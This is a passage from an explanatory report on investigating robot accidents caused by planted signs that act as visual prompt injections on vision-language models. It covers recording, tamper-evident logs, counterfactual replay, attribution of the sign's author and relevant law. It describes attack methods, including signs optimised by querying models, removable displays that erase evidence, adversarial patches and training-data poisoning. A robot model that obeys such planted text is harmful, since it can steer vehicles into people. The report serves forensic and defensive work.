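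The draft suggests saving motor and sensor values every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. If a robot can read a sign for two seconds as it passes, a ten-second interval captures it on only

$$\frac{2 \text{ s}}{10 \text{ s}} = 20\%$$

of passes. Saving each frame that goes to the planner would close this gap, because the recorder would then have every picture that could have influenced a plan.

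Storage need not prevent this. The draft's example image takes up 307,200 bytes. At one image every ten seconds, that comes to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, so a one-terabyte drive would hold roughly a year of images. At one image per second, it would hold more than five weeks. Several high-resolution cameras would fill it much faster.

A robot can also copy its records elsewhere before it overwrites them. In *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022), Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues describe a prototype recorder they built for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. They planned to copy its data to a central server whenever a robot finished a mission and returned to its charging station.

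### Making alterations and gaps visible

The draft standard's checksum can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate changes, because anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum for it. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose stronger protection for groups of software agents, although they have not built the system. Their design links each record to the one before it:

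$$h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\Vert\, r_k).$$

Here $r_k$ is record number $k$, $\Vert$ joins two pieces of data, and $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing record 40 would change its fingerprint and every later one. Once the robot has sent fingerprint 100 to an outside organisation, its owner can't secretly rewrite record 40.

The design also numbers the records from each source, so a deleted record leaves a gap. But the numbering can't reveal a frame that never reached the recorder. The fingerprints can show that nobody has changed a frame since it arrived, but not that it was genuine at that point.

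### What the law requires robots to record

The European Union's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, the records must make it possible to identify risks and reconstruct how the system functioned. Sardianos and colleagues write that logs must be kept for at least six months, which they consider short compared with the time a lawsuit can take.

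A duty to record events doesn't necessarily include keeping camera images. An investigator might be able to reconstruct the order of events from a log of commands, plans and times, but couldn't use it to replay the model's decision. To make replay possible, a rule would have to explicitly require a record of the camera frame, the complete prompt and the model version.

Good records also matter to an injured person who has to prove what caused the harm. According to Sardianos and colleagues, a proposed EU law would have eased that burden by letting courts presume causation unless the defendant disproved it, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal.

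### How much an investigator can conclude

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to what they can access. White-box investigators have the model's parameters and training data, as its developer would. Grey-box investigators have the logs, prompts and settings of the installed system, as a robot's owner might. Black-box investigators have only the inputs and outputs.

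In one example, a financial assistant starts to promote a fraudulent product. Its developer can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the assistant can reconstruct part of the cause with medium confidence, and a regulator who has only the outputs can draw a conclusion only with low confidence. The framework has not yet been tested on a collection of real investigations.

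This ranking suits causes inside the model better than it suits planted signs. An investigator can test a sign by changing the input and checking whether the output changes, which doesn't require the model's parameters. An outside investigator with the exact input and access to the same model version could run this test well. White-box access would matter more if the investigator suspected an object had triggered a backdoor.

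### Changing the conditions of a recorded accident

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes software that looks for the causes of self-driving accidents by changing the recorded conditions. It rebuilds the accident in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it, then searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the accident. The traffic must behave much as it did before the accident, because otherwise the software could prevent a collision by stopping every vehicle.

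Next, ROCAS compares the messages between the car's software modules in the two runs to find the module that first behaved differently. It then searches that module's settings for a change that would also have prevented the accident.

In one case, a car stopped suddenly in a roundabout. A model estimated whether the car should brake, and a rule applied the brakes if the estimate exceeded 0.1. A red truck ahead, which looked partly like a red traffic light, raised the estimate to about 0.2. The car drove on when the researchers removed the truck, and also when they left it in place but raised the threshold to 0.5. Changing the speed limit made no difference. The truck and the threshold were therefore both causes, in the sense that changing either one prevented the stop. A planted sign and how readily a robot obeys it could be joint causes in the same way.

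Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated cases of 12 types. It identified a triggering object for every type and a responsible setting for ten of them. The other two involved abilities the driving system lacked, such as avoiding a vehicle about to hit the car from the side. ROCAS had to narrow its search to one module because Apollo, one of the two driving systems tested, has 1,114 settings. Without that step, the search found no responsible setting in 12 hours.

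ROCAS would need changes to handle planted signs, because it can alter the position of a traffic cone, the colour of a car or the weather, but it doesn't alter the words on a sign. When a system is built as one neural network, as many VLAs are, ROCAS can identify the triggering object but not the responsible module or setting.

### Replaying a decision with and without the sign

Suppose a delivery robot turns into a service corridor and hits a trolley, and the stored frame shows a notice at the corner. The investigator prepares three versions of the frame and runs each one 100 times with the same command, prompt, memory and model version. The results below are invented.

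| Version of the frame | Runs in which the model chooses the corridor |
|---|---|
| Sign kept | 84 |
| Words masked with the colour of the paper | 6 |
| Neutral note of the same size in the same place | 9 |

Investigators have to replay the unchanged frame first, to check that the replay reproduces the original decision. If the model rarely chooses the corridor even with the sign in view, the replay might be missing something, such as an entry in the robot's memory, or the original decision might have been a rare one.

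The drop from 84 to 6 means that the words mattered. The neutral note tests whether any writing would have had the same effect. If it had led to the corridor in 80 runs, something about a written note other than its message would have been the main cause of the turn. It did so in only 9, so the particular wording is the likely cause. Masking can itself affect a model, so the investigator should also mask an equally large area elsewhere in the frame and check that the model still chooses the corridor.

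The fruit-sorting trials included both a masked note and a neutral one.

Replaying a single frame tests only one decision. If the robot planned again every few seconds, the investigator would have to mask the sign in each frame. After the first plan that differs, the later recorded frames no longer show what the robot would have seen, because it would have been somewhere else. The investigator then needs a simulator that can generate the camera's view from the new position. Burbano and colleagues used one to repeat their drone's approach with and without the sign.

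A second sign can hide the effect of the first. Suppose two notices send the robot into the corridor in 90% of runs. With either one masked, the rate is still 88%, but with both masked, it falls to 5%. Testing the notices one at a time would suggest that neither mattered much. Sardianos and colleagues deal with a similar problem among software agents by comparing the effect of removing the whole group, $v(A)$, with the sum of the effects of removing each member:

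$$\rho = \frac{v(A) - \sum_{a} v(a)}{v(A)} = \frac{0.85 - (0.02 + 0.02)}{0.85} \approx 0.95.$$

A value near 1 means that the members together produced the result, although removing any one of them would have changed little.

### From two rates to a probability of causation

Let $p_1$ be the rate of the harmful action with the sign and $p_0$ the rate without it. The excess fraction is

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}.$$

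The excess fraction estimates the share of harmful actions that would not have happened without the sign. The difference $p_1 - p_0$ measures how much more often the action happens when the sign is present. After an accident, the excess fraction is usually more useful, because the action has already happened and the question is whether it depended on the sign.

For the sign on the parked robotic car in *CHAI*, the rates give

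$$\text{GPT-4o: } \frac{87.76 - 4.28}{87.76} \approx 0.95, \qquad \text{InternVL: } \frac{54.29 - 17.40}{54.29} \approx 0.68.$$

With GPT-4o, about 88 of every 100 pictures with the sign led to a command to proceed, compared with about 4 of every 100 without it. So at most 4 of those 88 commands would have occurred without the sign, and at least 84, or 95%, depended on it.

Reading this number as the probability that a sign caused a particular action requires three assumptions.

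- The two sets of pictures must differ only in the sign. If the pictures without it also had better light or a more visible obstacle, some of the difference would be due to that.
- The sign must never prevent the action in a case where it would otherwise have happened. If a model sometimes stops because a sign looks suspicious, the excess fraction is too low, and the true probability lies somewhere between it and an upper limit of $(1 - p_0)/p_1$, or 1 if that is smaller.
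- The case under investigation must resemble the tests. A rate from photographs of a small robotic car in a university building says little about a delivery van in the rain.

*CHAI* doesn't fully meet the first assumption. Its pictures without an attack lacked both the object and the words, so the excess fractions measure the combined effect of the two. If a blank board alone had raised InternVL's rate from 17% to 30%, the share due to the words would fall from 0.68 to 0.45. For GPT-4o, that share would still be 0.89 if a blank board had raised the rate to 10%.

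The InternVL figure is also less certain because its rates varied more. If each of its two rates moved toward the other by its full reported spread, the excess fraction would fall to 0.18. The same change would reduce GPT-4o's to 0.86. An excess fraction above one half means that the sign more than doubled the rate of the action, and only GPT-4o's would still be above that level.

Even a high excess fraction applies only to the model's decision. The investigator still has to show that the robot carried out the decision and that the resulting movement caused the injury.

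### Random outputs and retired models

Because a model's answers vary, one replay proves little. Burbano and colleagues repeated their attacks but could not guarantee that others would get identical results. Sardianos and colleagues propose recording the random seed, the sampling settings, a fingerprint of the model version and the replies from any outside tools. When a run can't be repeated exactly, they propose running many replays and reporting the uncertainty.

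The number of runs matters most when the action never happens without the sign. If it happens in none of 10 such runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it happens in none of 100, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

Replay may be impossible if the developer has updated or withdrawn the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version and settings produced a given output. This would confirm which model the investigator needs, but the developer would also have to keep that version available. Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim if a cloud model may have changed. An operator can reduce the risk that the model has changed by running the replay as soon as possible after an accident.

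### Explanations and patches without words

A model's explanation can suggest which sign to test, but it can't replace the test. *HANSARD* records an agent's account of its reasoning as something that needs explaining, with no causal link to the action.

An adversarial patch may contain no readable text, and the investigator may not know which part of the picture to mask. The investigator can then cover a different part in each set of replays and look for the one that changes the robot's action when covered. With a grid of 64 squares and 20 runs for each, this takes 1,280 runs. The control should be a random pattern of the same size rather than a neutral note, because any unfamiliar pattern can disturb a robot.

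### Privacy of people in the pictures

The frames needed for replay also show patients, customers and passers-by. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that investigators' access has to be balanced against privacy and confidentiality. Blurring people's faces before storage would protect their privacy, but it would also change the input, and a model might respond differently to a blurred pedestrian during replay.

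A robot could instead encrypt the original frames and delete them after a few weeks unless someone reports an incident. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping the fingerprints for years and disclosing the recorded content only under legal process. A fingerprint can confirm that a surviving frame is authentic, but nobody can recover a deleted frame from it. If an injured person comes forward after the frames are deleted, replay is no longer possible.

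## Identifying who placed the sign

Counterfactual replay can show that a robot entered a service corridor because of a notice, but not who put the notice there or what they intended. An attacker who breaks into a robot's command channel may leave a login, a network address or a history of commands. After an attack with a planted sign, the robot's logs contain only the operator's commands and pictures of the notice. The person who wrote the notice may have left hours before the robot passed, or may have asked someone else to put it up.

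Unlike a hacker working from another country, whoever placed the sign had to go to the location, and that visit can leave its own evidence.

### What remains after someone removes the sign

An attacker who owns the rooftop where a drone lands is easy to find, although a tenant or trespasser could have used the same roof. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who brings a removable display and deletes the message afterwards "to remove evidence". This attacker is harder to identify, but the display may still contain the image file, a shop may have a record of selling the display, and a neighbour may remember someone carrying it upstairs.

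A paper sign can carry fingerprints, and investigators may find the matching file on a computer or printer. If the person who placed the sign takes it away, investigators lose most of this evidence. The robot's pictures may still show the handwriting, the size of the sheet and how it was attached.

If the sign is in a language that few bystanders read, as Burbano and colleagues suggest, fewer witnesses may remember it or be able to repeat its text. The language doesn't affect the robot's recordings, however, and investigators can have the text translated later. They should not assume the author speaks the language, because anyone can use a translation program.

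If an attacker designed a sign by querying a model, records of those queries may be better evidence than the printed sign. When the attacker runs a search like *CHAI*'s on a commercial service, the provider may have an account name, payment details and a series of pictures of the same roof with different signs on it. Burbano and colleagues used GPT-4o this way, but they ran InternVL on their own computer, so any records of those queries would be only on that machine. A person who writes one note by hand and never tests it leaves no queries. Even a full set of queries proves only that someone worked on such a sign, since a security researcher's account would look much the same.

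### Narrowing the time of placement

Robots that passed the spot earlier can help establish when the sign went up, even if they ignored it. The times below are invented, for a notice at the corner of a warehouse corridor.

| Time | Source | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | First robot | Bare wall |
| 09:32 | Second robot | A trolley hides the wall |
| 09:48 | Third robot, which keeps to its route | Notice on the wall |
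| 10:05 | Fourth robot, which turns and hits someone | Notice on the wall |
| 10:20 | Supervisor's phone | Bare wall |

The notice went up between 09:10 and 09:48 and came down between 10:05 and 10:20. Suppose 40 people were at work, and door records place six of them near the corridor during the first period and two of those six there during the second. Investigators would interview those two first. Neither necessarily put the notice up, because a cleaner may have thrown away a notice that someone else had left. The robots' clocks also have to agree, since an error of a few minutes could add or remove a suspect.

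More frequent pictures shorten the period. If robots pass at random times, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and a share $v$ of passes leaves a usable picture of the wall, the average gap between the pictures on either side of the placement is

$$W = \frac{2}{\lambda v} \text{ hours}.$$

This is twice the average interval between usable pictures, because a long gap is more likely than a short one to contain the moment of placement. With six passes an hour and a picture from every pass, $W$ is 20 minutes. If the robots save a picture on only 20% of passes, $W$ rises to 100 minutes. Someone who waits until the corridor is empty to place the sign will tend to choose a longer gap than the formula predicts.

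### A missing stop sign in Florida

Uncertainty about when someone removed a stop sign was central to *Miller v. State* (2001), a Florida District Court of Appeal case. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, a lorry hit a car at a junction in Hillsborough County, killing the car's three occupants. Investigators found the junction's stop sign on the ground. Thomas Miller, Christopher Cole and Nissa Baillie admitted stealing other signs within five miles of the junction, but denied touching this one.

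The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that there were no fingerprints on the stop sign and that no eyewitnesses placed the three defendants at the scene. An expert testified that the sign appeared to have been pulled from the ground rather than knocked down by a vehicle. This was evidence that someone had removed it, but not of who had done so. A jury convicted all three of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15.

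Trial testimony established that the stop sign was still standing the day before the crash. The defendants said they had taken the other signs on a Friday evening, and a prosecution witness had seen those signs at their home a couple of days before the crash. To link the thefts to the stop sign, the prosecution relied on a friend who testified, "I believe they said the day before." The prosecutor twice told the jury that the friend was "relatively certain", and she encouraged jurors to judge Miller's honesty by his eye movements.

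The appeal court reversed Miller's manslaughter convictions because of these remarks and ordered a new trial. It did the same for the other two defendants in *Cole v. State* (2001) and *Baillie v. State* (2001). Two of the three judges in Miller's case thought the evidence was just strong enough for a jury to consider. The third would have acquitted him of manslaughter because the prosecution had not shown that the stop sign was removed around the time of the thefts. The National Registry of Exonerations, a database of people cleared after a conviction, lists the case.

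Pictures from passing cars might have narrowed the time of the removal from about a day to a few minutes, and police could have checked where the three were then. The case also shows the risk of attributing a sign to someone because they have done similar things before. If an employee has put up joke notices for robots all over a warehouse and a notice causes an injury, that employee is an obvious suspect, but someone else may have written the notice that caused it.

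### What the author intended

Suppose the notice in the warehouse said the main corridor was closed. A cleaner may have put it up while the floor was wet and forgotten to take it down. A colleague may have meant it as a joke, a striking worker as a protest, or an attacker as a way to send robots into people. Many people who write notices don't know that robots read them. An advertisement that invites passers-by to turn around, for example, could mislead a robot, just as the artwork misled GPT-4o into refusing a harmless request.

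Investigators need evidence about the notice beyond its text. A notice that addresses robots directly, or hangs at the height of a robot's camera where few people would look, suggests that its author expected a robot to read it. Records of someone testing the wording on a model are stronger evidence, particularly if that person rejected versions that didn't make the model choose the dangerous route. Someone who takes the notice down straight after an accident may be trying to hide it, or may be frightened because they never expected it to hurt anyone.

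The author can also learn how a notice affects robots after putting it up. Someone who posts a joke notice, sees that it is making robots turn into a busy corridor and leaves it there is harder to excuse than someone who never finds out.

### Offences involving road signs and vehicles

In England and Wales, section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* (*Causing danger to road-users*) makes it an offence to intentionally put anything on or over a road, interfere with a vehicle, or interfere with traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause. The danger must be obvious to a reasonable person. Traffic equipment includes traffic signs and other things that a highway authority has lawfully placed on or near a road, so defacing a stop sign can fall under the section.

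The section can also cover a genuine sign in the wrong place. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v D* (High Court of Justice, 2006), a 16-year-old and a friend moved a recycling centre's "Site Closed" sign into a traffic lane on the Isle of Portland around midnight. A car later crashed beyond it, and both women inside died. Nobody disputed who had moved the sign. The first judge accepted that the sign wasn't traffic equipment and changed the charge to putting a thing on a road.

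He then dismissed the case, because a careful driver at the legal speed could have avoided the sign. The High Court of Justice overruled him, holding that the test was whether a reasonable bystander, who would know that many motorists drive badly, would see an obvious danger. It sent the case back for a fresh trial, so the judgment doesn't establish whether the youth was guilty. The prosecution didn't have to prove that the sign had caused the crash, which makes this offence easier to prove than manslaughter when a replay is inconclusive.

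In Portland, a metal board about four feet by three was dangerous because it was in the path of traffic, regardless of what it said. A sheet of paper on a wall is dangerous only if a vehicle obeys it, and a court might decide that an ordinary bystander wouldn't foresee that. But the court must also consider anything the accused is shown to have known. Someone who wrote the sign and tested it on a driving model would find it much harder to argue that the danger wasn't obvious.

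In a joint report in January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission concluded that section 22A already covers most dangerous interference with self-driving vehicles, including blocking a sensor or confusing it with a laser. A readable sign does neither, because the camera works normally. If the sign is on a private wall beside the road, prosecutors might have to persuade a court that showing words to a vehicle counts as interfering with it.

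The two commissions recommended a more serious offence when a breach of section 22A causes an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. The prosecution would have to prove that the accused intended to interfere, but not that they intended harm or recognised the risk. Prosecutors can already charge manslaughter after a death, and did so successfully in *R v Meeking* (2012). Critics of that case argue that section 22A is essentially an offence of negligence, and so too weak a basis for the type of manslaughter charged.

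The commissions chose not to make minor tampering a crime, such as splashing mud on a road sign without causing damage or obvious danger. They also found that some offences assume a human driver. For example, a 2018 law against shining lasers at vehicles applies only if the beam is likely to dazzle or distract a person in control. According to the Scottish Law Commission's summary of the report, people who lifted an automated pizza delivery vehicle onto a bus shelter would apparently have committed no offence in England and Wales.

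### Robots on pavements and indoors

Section 22A covers a pavement beside a carriageway, because the pavement is part of the road. British traffic law generally counts separate footpaths and bridleways as roads too, according to *Road traffic law*, a guide on a driving-theory website, but section 22A expressly excludes them. A board placed on a roadside pavement to misdirect delivery robots could therefore count as a thing on a road, but one on a footpath across a park would not. It is less clear whether a small delivery robot counts as a motor vehicle, which would matter if the sign were on a wall instead.

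The section usually won't apply inside a hospital or warehouse, because it concerns danger to people or property on or near a road. Criminal damage can be committed anywhere, but something must be damaged. One court treated water-soluble paint on a pavement as damage, while another decided that spit on a raincoat was not, because it wiped off easily. A message painted on a hospital wall would probably qualify, but a note on a table would not, even if it caused a robot to deliver medicine to the wrong ward. If someone died, prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter, though the two commissions describe the limits of that offence as uncertain.

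Scotland's offence of culpable and reckless conduct applies both on and off the roads. It covers conduct that endangers the public or injures someone, if the person ignored an obvious danger or showed utter disregard for the consequences. A good reason for starting something is not a complete defence. One court convicted a farmer who had burned a field for a legitimate purpose but did nothing when smoke drifted over a road and led to a collision. A court might likewise convict someone who wrote an honest notice, saw it misdirecting robots and left it up.

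### Whether tricking a robot is hacking

Computer crime laws apply indoors and outdoors, but lawmakers wrote them for people who break into systems. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also covers deceiving a system through its sensors. In one of its examples, described in Quartz's *A legal question for the AI age*, an engineer at a driverless-car company tells the founder that she has found a way to deface a stop sign so that it misleads a car. The founder defaces a sign, and someone is hurt.

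In a passage that Boing Boing (2018) quotes, Calo and colleagues compare a company founder who alters a stop sign with a shoplifter who wears make-up to fool a shop's facial detector. Both have arguably sent a computer information in order to trick it, but the founder had no right to alter the sign, while the shoplifter may wear whatever make-up she likes. Someone who puts a misleading notice in their own shop window is closer to the shoplifter, because the notice may be lawful apart from its effect on passing robots. If the law covered all such deception, it might also cover security researchers, so Calo and colleagues want an exemption for research that improves systems or holds their makers to account.

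They also argue that a company that fails to anticipate this kind of trickery is as irresponsible as one with poor computer security. A victim might then have a claim against the robot's maker even if nobody finds the sign's author. In Britain, a 2018 law makes an insurer pay for injuries that a listed vehicle causes while driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from anyone else who is liable. That law doesn't cover hospital robots, so a patient hurt by one would need another basis for a claim.
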